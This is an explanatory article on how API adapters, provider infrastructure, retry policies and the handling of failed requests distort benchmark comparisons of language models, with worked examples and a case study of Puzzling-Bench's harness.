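# How adapters and serving infrastructure distort comparisons of language models, and how to control for it

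## What a comparison of language models measures

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, buyers and governments use benchmark scores to compare models. Most evaluators reach the models over a network, through software that translates their requests and servers belonging to the company that runs the model. The software and servers can raise or lower a score even when the model stays the same.

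Suppose an evaluator puts the same 1,000 questions to the same model through two different servers. Both servers run identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Through the first server, the model scores 80%. The second server is short of capacity and loses one reply in ten, which the evaluator's software counts as a wrong answer. The model still gets 80% of the other 900 questions right, or 720, so its score is 72%. A reader who sees only the two scores will conclude that one model is worse. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that a few percentage points often separate the top models on coding leaderboards, which is less than the eight-point difference here.

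### The path of one request

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Each task is the text of a question with its four options. The harness, the program that runs the benchmark, places this text in a prompt template, a fixed wording that may include instructions to think step by step and to end with a line giving the letter of the answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four popular harnesses and found that each used a different wording for GPQA-Diamond.

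The harness sends the prompt through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another and what it gets back. Companies' APIs name their settings and lay out their messages differently, so the harness needs an adapter, code that translates between the harness's common format and one company's. The request may then pass through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards it to one of several providers, the companies that run the model on their servers. If a model's developer has published its weights, many providers may offer it.

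The provider's server returns a status code, a three-digit number that indicates the outcome of the request. A code of 200 means success, 429 means the sender has made too many requests, and codes from 500 upwards mean a server fault. When a request fails, the harness receives a code but no answer from the model.

If the server accepts the request, it applies the chat template, a rule that turns the list of messages into one sequence of tokens. Tokens are the units a model reads and writes, such as short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. The template also inserts special markers that show where the user's words end and the model's begin. These have to match the markers used in the model's training.

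The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the reply is complete or reaches a length limit. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. If the model gives a token the raw score *z*, the token's probability at temperature *T* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). A high temperature spreads the probability over many tokens, a low one concentrates it on the most probable ones, and at temperature 0 the server always picks the most probable token. Setting the temperature to 0 does not reduce the model's uncertainty about its answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that it only hides the other answers the model might well have given. Evaluators also cannot always use temperature 0. *Invariant-Aware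 Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) ran most models at that setting, but used the provider's default for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which do not accept 0.

The model's output is still a raw sequence of tokens. A parser on the server splits it into the model's reasoning, its final answer and any tool calls. A tool call is a request to run a function, such as a calculator or a file search, and gives the function's name and inputs in a set format. The model can only write the request, so the surrounding software must recognise it and run the function. GPQA-Diamond needs no tools, but tests of agents, in which a model works through a task in many steps, depend on them at almost every step.

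The adapter translates the parsed reply back into the harness's format. The harness searches it for the letter, compares the letter with the answer key and records a one or a zero. The score is the average of these values. A refused request, a reply that was cut off, a misplaced marker in the chat template and a wrong answer can all be recorded as zero.

### Confounds, noise and bias

A comparison measures two backends, each consisting of a model and the adapter and provider's service through which the harness reaches it. A confound is a factor other than the model's capability that differs between the backends and changes the score. Suppose one model would score 80% and another 70% on a perfect connection. If both lose a tenth of their replies, they score 72% and 63%, so both scores are wrong but the order is unchanged. If only the better model loses replies, and it loses a fifth of them,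 it scores 64% and comes second.

Tests of agents have many possible confounds, because the agent also needs a computer to work on. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on the same tasks, changed only the available memory and processing power, and got scores six percentage points apart.

Some unwanted differences between scores are random variation rather than confounds. Two runs on the same backend will usually score slightly differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with three models and two scaffolds (the software that runs a model as an agent, with its prompts and tools). The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. One reason is that the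 provider's servers process many users' requests together in batches, which can slightly change the result of each.

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, distinguishes two kinds of error. Random error varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, with an average generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging over four runs halves the random scatter, and averaging over a hundred cuts it to a tenth, but averaging does not reduce systematic error, or bias.

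Lost replies bias a score, though they can look like noise when chance decides which questions are affected. A lost reply can never turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the losses only lower the score and don't cancel out over repeated runs. A hundred runs through the faulty server in the opening example would average 72%, still eight points too low.

Collecting more data can make it easier to mistake differences between servers for differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise. Comparing two models question by question on the same questions can reduce the data noise as well, since similar models tend to fail on the same ones. On HumanEval,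 a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the two methods together lower the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Both methods are worth using, but a more sensitive test also detects smaller differences between servers, which will appear in the results as significant differences between models.

In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% confidence intervals contain the true value less and less often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around the wrong number. The simulations concern choices such as the wording of the prompt and the model that grades the answers, but the same reasoning applies to anything that stays fixed throughout a test, such as the faulty server. With 100 questions, the interval around that server's 72% score runs from about 63% to 81% and still includes the correct 80%. With 10,000 questions,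 it runs from 71% to 73% and excludes the correct score.

Whether a nuisance is noise or a confound often depends on how the evaluator arranges the test. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates shift with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the API. This shift becomes a confound if an evaluator tests one model on Monday morning and its rival on Sunday night. Spreading both models' tests over the same several days turns it into noise, which is much better. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested three successive GPT models one after another over two weeks and shuffled the order of the questions only within each model's turn, so any change in the service during those weeks would be confounded with a change of model.

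### Three questions, one score

Whether something counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and people use the same score to answer different questions. If evaluators want to know which model is more capable, they are asking about the weights and should equalise or remove everything else. If they want to know which service works better for a user, the provider's speed, limits and failures are part of the service. If they want to know what a model can do at its best, as a government does when it assesses whether a model could help with a cyberattack, they deliberately adapt the prompts, tools and settings to each model.

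How an evaluator should treat a timeout depends on whether the comparison measures the model's capability or the service users receive. Suppose the harness waits ten minutes for a reply, gives up and records a zero. As a measure of capability the zero is a mistake, since nobody has seen the model's answer, and the evaluator should send the question again. As a measure of service it is a valid result, because a user would have waited ten minutes and got nothing, and a score that left it out would make the service look better than it is. An evaluator interested in best performance should set a time limit that rarely takes effect. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a computer, did this by giving every task eight hours, and its developers described the resulting drop in timeouts and errors as a reduction in measurement noise.

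A model can also time out because it writes far more than it needs to. The model itself causes that delay, but a harness that records only "timeout" doesn't distinguish it from a delay caused by a busy server.

Published results do mix up these questions. In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (2026), models built to reason at length translated worse than ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.77 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference. The paper's error analysis attributes the poor results largely to empty replies after timeouts and overloads. An empty reply matches none of the reference, so the scores reflect the state of the service on the days of the test more than how well DeepSeek-R1 translates.

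In *Age of LLM* (2026), models play a strategy game against each other. When a model's turn fails three times, the game pauses and replays the turn later, so the model does not lose a move because of a bad connection. But the paper also presents the number of failed attempts as a measure of each model's reliability, and this count combines the model's own errors with serving problems. Two Kimi models failed mostly by writing badly formed output. MiniMax M3 finished near the top despite 28 failed attempts, mostly timeouts, which the paper attributes in part to a slow provider.

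*What Aggregate Scores Miss* is more careful. It sorts every reply into one of six categories: correct, wrong, badly formatted, refused, cut off, or lost to an API error. It excludes API errors from the accuracy figure and reports them separately. It counts badly formatted replies as failures because a program that cannot read a reply is no better off than if the reply were wrong. This rule is sensible for a company deciding whether to move its software to a newer model, but it would be a poor way to find out which model is better at mathematics.

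Even an accurate measurement of one service may not apply to another. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested seven systems through both their APIs and their chat interfaces, five times each, and found that API scores did not reliably carry over to the chat interfaces.

A model's first score on a benchmark can be far below its best performance. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the score rose to 95% after its staff fixed faults in the grading and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. One fault was that the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12.

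Official guidance now tells evaluators to decide the purpose of an evaluation first. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of governments that work on AI testing, says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. NIST, the US standards institute, also puts the objective first in its draft guidance, though its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

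### Where the errors come from

Epoch AI divides the path of a request into benchmark setup, which is how the evaluator runs the test, and model access, which is how the evaluator reaches the model. Benchmark setup includes the prompts and sampling settings, the scaffold, an agent's computing environment, and the scoring. Model access includes the API and the code that calls it, any aggregator that gives access to many APIs, the provider, and how the provider deploys the model on its hardware. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's diagram of these eight parts, which labels scaffolds and providers "high impact".

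Evaluators control most of the setup. Prompts seem to matter less than they once did, at least for simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the variation expected from only 198 questions. Scaffolds matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, switching only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

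Epoch AI judges that the largest source of evaluation errors is model access, specifically bugs and instabilities at the provider. New models are especially affected, because providers tend to serve them badly at first and everyone wants to test them at once. Epoch AI also states that the scaffold has the biggest single effect on performance. The two claims are compatible if the scaffold's effect is not counted as an error, since evaluators can choose and report their scaffold but do not control a provider's bugs, which often occur without notice.

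The judgement comes from people who run benchmarks for a living, and they support it with an experiment on several open models at different providers, not a count of errors by cause. The nearest thing to such a count is *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), which studies faults in evaluation harnesses, the evaluator's own software. The most persistent cause it found was missing validation, where one stage passes the next data with the right form but the wrong meaning. This was the only cause that accounted for more than a tenth of the faults at each of a harness's five stages, and it reached 22.7% at the assessment stage. The study counts software faults, not points lost on benchmarks, so it cannot settle whether harnesses or providers distort scores more. It does suggest that evaluators should not be too quick to blame the provider.

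In its experiment comparing providers, Epoch AI also scored requests that still failed after several retries as wrong answers, which makes an unreliable provider look worse than continuing to resend them would. For its public benchmark results, which measure models, it clears all errors before reporting a score, except in extreme cases.

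## How a harness translates requests for each provider

Most harnesses write every request in one common format, and an adapter rewrites it for each provider. The common format is usually Chat Completions, OpenAI's API for chat applications. A request in this format has a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, and named fields for the settings. Epoch AI notes that all providers offer an "OpenAI-compatible" interface, which accepts requests in this format, so a harness can reach many models with little code.

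A compatible interface may accept a request without acting on every field. An adapter or server can rename a field, fill in a default if the harness omitted it, reject the request because of it, or silently drop it. Renaming is harmless as long as the value keeps its meaning, and a rejection is visible. Silent defaults and dropped fields distort a comparison more, because the model runs with settings that differ from those in the evaluator's records.

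### What compatibility covers

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that a model's name does not identify what a customer actually uses. They define a hosted model as a "service object":

S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

Here v is the model variant, p the provider, π the API format and how the provider implements it, W the amount of text the endpoint accepts, C the price, L the distribution of speeds and delays, R the reliability, and t the time of measurement. Two endpoints with the same v can differ in everything else. A benchmark score also depends on the harness's own adapter, which the definition leaves out.

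Li and colleagues sent test requests to 18 providers in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. Their data come from the last quarter of 2025 and from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to providers and employs several of the researchers. On average, 12.2 providers supported a given model in OpenAI's format and 3.6 in Anthropic's. Li and colleagues report an average adoption rate of 29.7% for Anthropic's format, with models ranging from 14.3% (Qwen3-30B-A3B) to 50.0% (Kimi-K2-Thinking). The rate seems to count only providers that offer the model, since 3.6 out of 18 would be 20%. An evaluator who wants to use Anthropic's format for open models therefore has far fewer providers to choose from.

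Providers that accept the same format can still report failures differently. Some endpoints returned the success code 200 with an empty body or an error message inside. Others reported faults on their own servers as 400, the code for a badly formed request. An adapter that checks only the status code will pass an empty body to the harness as the model's answer. Li and colleagues give no rates for these faults, only descriptions such as "very high" and "occasional". They also did not measure answer quality, and a routing company has an interest in finding that hosts differ.

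### One request in three formats

Suppose a harness runs an agent with one tool, sets temperature to 0 and reasoning effort (which controls how much a model thinks before it answers) to high, and asks for four answers to each task. The table shows this request in Chat Completions and in two native formats, OpenAI's newer Responses API (for GPT-5.6) and Anthropic's Messages API (for Claude Opus 5.5). Most of the field names come from OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* and from the documentation of two adapters, LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* and LLM-Rosetta's *Provider Reasoning Behavior*.

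| Setting | Chat Completions | OpenAI Responses | Anthropic Messages | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | `messages`, role `system` | `instructions` | `system` | Possibly its place in the conversation |
| Task | `messages`, role `user` | `input` | `messages`, role `user` | Nothing |
| Temperature | `temperature: 0` | left out | left out | The value 0, which neither model accepts |
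| Reasoning effort | `reasoning_effort: "high"` | `reasoning.effort: "high"` | `output_config.effort: "high"` | Nothing, though "high" can mean different amounts of thinking |
| Output limit | `max_completion_tokens: 32000` | `max_output_tokens: 32000` | `max_tokens: 32000` | Nothing |
| Number of answers | `n: 4` | left out | left out | Three answers, unless the adapter sends four requests |
| Tool inputs | `tools[0].function.parameters` | `tools[0].parameters` | `tools[0].input_schema` | Nothing, if the adapter rebuilds the definition correctly |
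| Reasoning from earlier turns | no standard field | `reasoning` items in `input` | thinking blocks in `messages` | All of it, if the harness stores only Chat Completions fields |

**System prompts.** Putting the system prompt in a provider's equivalent field can change its position in the model's input. According to OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, the `instructions` field comes after the input for GPT-6.2 and later models. An adapter that always uses this field therefore places the system prompt after the question for these models, but may have placed it elsewhere for older ones. The Responses API also lets a harness continue a conversation by giving the ID of the previous response, but this does not carry over the instructions. If the adapter sends them only once, the agent has no system prompt from the second turn on.

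Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that accepts Chat Completions requests for Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer joins all system messages and moves them to the start of the conversation. If a harness sends a system message late in a task to warn an agent that two minutes remain, the warning will appear at the start of the conversation. Adapters rearrange other messages too. For example, Bifrost merges consecutive tool results into a single user message, according to its conversion guide, *Anthropic*.

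Some requests differ before a harness translates them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's simple-evals harness gives a one-line system prompt to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long one to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none to reasoning models. Of the four harnesses Epoch AI examined, one had a default temperature of 0, two had 0.5 and one had 1.0.

**Sampling settings.** Adapters and routers differ in how they handle settings that a provider doesn't support. According to LiteLLM's *Drop Unsupported Params*, the adapter stops with an error by default, but if the user sets `drop_params` to true, it removes the unsupported setting and continues. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* says that, by default, the router can send a request to a provider that will ignore an unsupported setting. For a few fields, including tools and the response format, OpenRouter prefers providers that support them.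 An evaluator can set `require_parameters` to true to exclude all providers that would ignore any field in the request.

Anthropic's layer does several of these things. It ignores `seed`, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, and lowers any temperature above 1 to 1. For Claude 4.7 and later models, it rejects any temperature below 1. An evaluator who requests temperature 0 for every model and lets the adapter drop unsupported settings will run some models at 0 and others at 1. Judging by Epoch AI's runs on GPQA-Diamond, this difference probably matters little on a simple test.

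**Reasoning effort.** Losing the effort setting can matter much more, because it changes how long the model thinks. On GPT-5.1, OpenAI sets the default effort to none, so a harness that omits the field tests the model with its reasoning switched off. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores `reasoning_effort`. Epoch AI found a similar fault when it reached gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter. Bedrock did not receive the right effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Evaluators can check for this fault by running the model at low and high effort. If the scores and token counts are the same, the setting is probably not reaching the model.

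Providers also accept different effort levels. In June 2026, LLM-Rosetta tested seven levels on the providers' official APIs. OpenAI's accepted low, medium and high, Anthropic's accepted those and two higher levels, and MiniMax's Anthropic-style interface accepted all seven. An accepted level may not have a distinct effect. Older Claude models instead take a budget of thinking tokens, which LiteLLM converts to an effort level when it translates a request into OpenAI's format, so two different budgets can become the same level.

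Anthropic's native API rejects requests without an output limit, so LiteLLM adds one when the harness doesn't. If an evaluator sets no limit for any model, Claude may therefore be the only model whose requests include one.

Tool definitions can lose their guarantees in translation. In OpenAI's format, `strict` makes the model's tool calls follow the specified schema exactly. Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores this setting, so Claude can return malformed calls that strict checking would prevent. Some combinations of model and settings fail outright. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests that force it to call a tool, and from GPT-5.4 onwards OpenAI does not support tool calls in Chat Completions with reasoning set to none. After translation, faults in the chat template on the provider's server can also damage tool calls.

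### Reasoning from earlier turns

The best-measured loss is the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Each time an agent calls a tool, the harness sends the model a new request with the result. In Chat Completions, the harness has to resend the whole conversation, and the standard format has no field for the model's reasoning. The resent conversation includes the fact that the model opened a file, for example, but not why it did so or what it planned to do next.

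OpenAI's Responses API was designed to avoid this. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) explains that OpenAI hides the raw reasoning from developers. The harness therefore cites the previous response's ID or sends back a reasoning item, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

OpenAI's migration guide reports a 3% improvement on SWE-bench from using Responses with reasoning models such as GPT-5, with the same prompt and setup. Epoch AI cites this as up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it made or whether the 3% means percentage points. If it made only one run with Responses and one without, the gain could be noise, given the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

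The evidence is somewhat better for tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better through Responses, and they attribute the gain entirely to preserved reasoning. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* gives figures from OpenAI's prompting guide that may come from the same comparison. In those figures, the score rose from 73.9% to 78.2%, a gain of 4.3 points, or about 6% of the original score. OpenAI still recommends Responses over Chat Completions for its current reasoning models.

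MiniMax (2025) reported a much larger effect for its open model M2, which it trained to alternate between reasoning and tool use. The company compared runs that kept the reasoning from earlier turns with runs that discarded it:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (a later version of tau-bench) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
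| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

A harness can keep or lose a model's reasoning through either MiniMax's own API or standard Chat Completions, so Epoch AI's description of the 23 points as the difference between the two is slightly misleading. MiniMax's OpenAI-compatible API returns the reasoning in an extra field, `reasoning_details`, and a harness preserves the reasoning by sending that field back. Anthropic's format also has a place for reasoning, but MiniMax found that many applications leave the reasoning out of the next request. Claude's compatibility layer doesn't return Claude's thinking, so a harness that uses it has no reasoning to send back.

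MiniMax doesn't report how many runs it did, and it sells the API it recommends. Still, a 23-point difference is hard to attribute to chance, though the 2.2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified may well be noise. Both companies' figures suggest that scores drop less on coding than on customer service. Perhaps a coding agent can recover much of its earlier thinking by rereading the files it has changed, but neither company tested this.

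Discarding the reasoning also hurts some models more than others, so giving every model the same interface does not make a comparison fair. If M2 lost 23 points and GPT-5 lost 4.3 on the same test, the gap between them would shift by almost 19 points. The two figures come from different versions of tau-bench, so this is only a rough indication, but it is a good reason to use each provider's own interface.

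Preserved reasoning was also one of the two changes in OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games. Its harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, a Responses setting that condenses a long conversation. The tripled score reflects both changes, so it does not measure the effect of preserved reasoning alone.

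### A case: Puzzling-Bench

*PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents its adapter unusually well, so the adapter's effects are easy to trace. The benchmark consists of puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange, and the main comparison tests nine models on 255 of them. Requests pass through a shim, a thin layer of code that accepts OpenAI's format and turns each request into a command for one of two agent programs, called harness A and harness B in the paper.

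The benchmark requested an output limit of 4,096 tokens, which the shim recorded but could not enforce. Depending on the model, between 7% and 63% of replies exceeded the limit, and none was cut off. If someone repeats the test through an API that enforces the limit, the API will cut off many replies, and the models that write the most will probably score lower.

Harness A added a system prompt of about 7,500 characters, while the benchmark's own instructions have fewer than 300. Harness B added a different prompt. Although Sharma and colleagues had disabled tools, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote out imitation tool calls in 15 replies, perhaps because the added prompt came from a program built for agents.

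Harness A also fixed the temperature at 0, according to the paper. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and harness A ran Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 without reported problems. If the rule applied at the time, some software must have removed the setting before the requests reached the models. The data saved with each reply don't include the temperature, so readers can't check whether this happened.

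The largest known difference is in thinking. Harness A ran its models at medium effort, except for Kimi K3, which rejects any effort setting and used its default. Harness B ran three older Claude models with no limit on thinking. Sharma and colleagues name two comparisons as confounded for this reason:

| Older model, harness B, unlimited thinking | Newer model, harness A, medium effort |
|---|---|
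| Claude Opus 4.8: 62.9% | Claude Opus 5.5: 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5: 49.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 47.8% |

The results section nevertheless reports no measurable gain from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5 wrote about 8,000 tokens per puzzle and Sonnet 5.5 about 1,500. If extra thinking helps on these puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 may well be better when both models get the same amount. The same doubt applies to any comparison across the two harnesses, such as Opus 4.8's 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in harness A.

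A separate, larger run of Claude Haiku 4.5 provides weak evidence about how much the harness mattered. After a login failure, the team had to redo 266 puzzles, and used harness A for them. Haiku scored 25.2% on these and 25.5% on the rest. The similar scores are mildly reassuring, but the two groups contained different puzzles, and a stronger model might gain more from unlimited thinking.

The comparison at the top of the ranking is safer because GPT-6.1 Sol (74.8%) and Opus 5.5 (66.1%) both ran in harness A at medium effort, and few of their replies went missing. Timed-out puzzles are a bigger problem for Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, whose scores each leave out 20 or more puzzles.

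## Failed requests, retries and rate limits

The puzzles missing from Kimi K3's and Grok 4.7's scores are errored items, which are test items that never got a usable reply. Retrying failed requests usually reduces the number of errored items. The harness's rule for scoring those that remain can change a model's score by several points.

### How requests fail

A 429 error usually means that the evaluator has reached a rate limit, the provider's cap on requests or tokens per unit of time. OpenAI applies its limits to a whole organisation, so a colleague's job can use up the allowance in the middle of a benchmark run. OpenAI's *Error codes* also lists four causes of a 429 that are unrelated to speed and that retrying doesn't fix, such as an empty credit balance or a monthly spending limit. In these cases, a harness that treats every 429 alike will keep retrying and then record an error for every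 remaining item. If the benchmark runs in order of subject or difficulty, the lost items will all come from the last subjects or difficulty levels.

The harness needs to read an error's type and message as well as its status code, because the code alone can mislead. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, an account that reaches its monthly spend cap gets a 429, but one that reaches a limit the customer set usually gets a 400, the code for a badly formed request.

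Anthropic uses error code 500 for internal faults, 504 for requests that took too long and 529 for overload. OpenAI uses 503 for overload, and also for a "Slow Down" error that follows a sudden increase in one customer's traffic. The remedy is to return to the original request rate, hold it for at least 15 minutes and then increase it gradually. A benchmark run that starts by sending hundreds of requests at once could easily trigger this error.

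Some failed requests still return the success code 200. Many harnesses use streaming, in which the server sends the reply in pieces as the model writes it. The server sends the 200 before the first piece, so if the request fails partway through, the harness has a success code and only part of an answer. Anthropic warns that its standard error handling doesn't cover this case. A harness that joins the pieces without checking that the reply finished properly may score a fragment as a complete answer.

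A reply can also be complete but empty. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and a normal end-of-turn marker, typically after a tool result. The harness may cause this if it adds text after every tool result, because Claude can pick up the pattern and end its turn so that the user's text can follow. Resending the same conversation is then unlikely to help, so the evaluator has to change how the harness builds the messages.

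Content filters can also leave replies incomplete. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a possible policy violation in Claude's output, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal". A harness that reads only the text gets an answer that breaks off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers retrying such requests on a fallback model. This makes sense for an application, but in a benchmark it would credit one model with another model's answers. Filters probably block some subjects much more than others, so the incomplete answers are unlikely to be spread evenly over the test.

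### Retrying with backoff

A typical retry loop works as follows:

1. The harness sends the request, and stops if a usable reply arrives.
2. If the request fails, the harness checks whether the fault is likely to be temporary. Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* recommends retrying after dropped connections and after the codes 408 (request timeout), 429 and 500 upwards. Most other codes in the 400s indicate a fault in the request, which will fail again.
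3. The harness looks for a `Retry-After` header in the response, which gives the time to wait. If there is none, it calculates a wait of its own.
4. The calculated wait doubles after each failure, up to a maximum. This is exponential backoff. The harness also varies the wait at random, which is called jitter.
5. After a fixed number of retries, the harness gives up and records an errored item.

Jitter matters because a harness usually has many requests running at once. If the server refuses 100 of them at the same moment and all 100 retry exactly one second later, they will probably overload it again, whereas random waits spread the retries out.

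Supermodel, a site that documents software, reproduces the calculation in Anthropic's Python library. In mathematical form, the wait is

wait = min(d · 2^k, D) · (1 − u/4)

where d is the first delay, k is the number of retries already made, D is the longest delay allowed and u is a random number between 0 and 1. Jitter can therefore shorten the wait by up to a quarter. The library follows a `Retry-After` header only if it specifies 60 seconds or less. If the header specifies two minutes, the library falls back on the formula and may return too early.

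If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, then a request with r retries fails completely with probability

p^(r+1)

With p = 10%, one item in a thousand would still fail after two retries, and one in a million after five. On these figures, errored items would hardly matter.

But failures often come in bursts. Suppose a server refuses 2% of requests for nine-tenths of the time and 82% for the remaining tenth, an average of 10%. If all three attempts fall in the same period, the share of requests that fail completely is 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³, or about 5.5%, which is 55 times the simple formula's prediction. Almost all of these failures occur in the bad periods. The formula underestimates complete failures whenever the failure rate varies over time and a request's attempts fall close together.

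*~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a post by Tudor_Andreescu on Google's developer forum, describes what looks like such a case. About 4.6% of 1,987 requests to Gemini models still returned a 429 after as many as five retries with backoff and jitter. The post describes several days with almost no errors and then spikes on particular days. If failures were independent, around 60% of all individual attempts would have had to fail to leave that many failed requests. This is one user's account, but it fits how the service works. Google Cloud's standard pay-as-you-go customers share capacity, so traffic spikes can cause a 429 even for a customer well below their own quota.

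Adding more quick retries does little when a burst of errors lasts an hour. It is better to finish the run, wait, and then resend the failed requests.

### What client libraries do by default

Harnesses often reach a provider through its client library, a package of code that sends requests and usually retries some failures itself. Default retry settings vary considerably. OpenAI's Python library, version 2.10.0, retries twice after connection errors, timeouts, 429s and server faults, according to a copy of its guide in Debian's software archive. A copy of the library's settings hosted by GeneNetwork gives a first delay of half a second and a maximum of eight seconds. Anthropic's library also retries twice. Google Cloud describes four retries in its Python library, with a first delay of about one second. The TypeScript version of Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, defaults to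 six attempts with a first delay of four seconds, according to its *Retry Strategies* documentation.

The table shows the waits these settings produce before jitter, if the server sends no `Retry-After` header.

| Client | Attempts | Waits between attempts, in seconds | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python library | 3 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 seconds |
| Google's Python library, as documented | 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 15 seconds |
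| Strands Agents (TypeScript) | 6 | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 124 seconds |

Suppose a harness tests a GPT model and a Gemini model through their makers' libraries, and both services reject every request for ten seconds. Unless a header specifies a longer wait, a GPT request sent at the start of that period will use up its three attempts and fail, while a Gemini request sent at the same moment will succeed on its last attempt. The results will show more errors for GPT, although the two services were equally unreliable.

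Even the documented default may not apply. A test file for Google's library (Google, 2025) checks that the library makes only one attempt if the user sets no retry options, but uses the default retries if the user passes an empty set of options. Perhaps the behaviour changed between versions. An evaluator who wants the same number of retries for every model should set it explicitly.

Harnesses and frameworks often add their own retries on top of the library's. If a harness retries five times after its first call, and the library makes three attempts per call, one item can generate 18 requests. Some libraries also limit retries across requests. An AWS client, for example, draws its retries from a shared quota and returns errors without retrying once the quota is empty. When many requests in a burst fail together, they can empty the quota quickly, so retries may stop when they are most needed.

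Retries also do little for an item that takes longer than the timeout. By default, OpenAI's library waits ten minutes for a reply and retries twice. If a model needs 12 minutes to answer a puzzle, all three attempts will time out, and the harness will have no answer after half an hour.

### Scoring the items that still have no reply

Let e be the share of items with errors, a_c the model's accuracy on the completed items, and a_e the accuracy it would have had on the errored items if they had completed. The true accuracy is

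A = (1 − e) · a_c + e · a_e

Most harnesses use one of two policies. They may score errored items as wrong, which gives (1 − e) · a_c. Subtracting the true accuracy leaves a bias of

−e · a_e

This score is too low by exactly the number of points the model would have earned on the errored items. Alternatively, they may exclude the errored items and report a_c, which gives a bias of

e · (a_c − a_e)

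This score is too high if the errored items are harder than the rest, and correct if they are equally hard.

For example, take e = 8%, a_c = 80% and a_e = 30%:

| Treatment of errored items | Score | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|
| All completed (the truth) | 76.0% | 0 |
| Scored as wrong | 73.6% | −2.4 |
| Excluded | 80.0% | +4.0 |

Neither policy is always safer. Excluding the errors distorts the score more than counting them as wrong when a_e is less than half of a_c, as it is here. If errors occur at random, as they might in a short overload, a_e equals a_c. Excluding them then gives the right score, while counting them as wrong lowers the score by 6.4 points.

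Either policy can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model completes every item. If it scores 78%, it is better than the model in the table, but excluding that model's errors puts the second model two points behind. If it scores 75%, it is worse, but scoring the errors as wrong puts it ahead.

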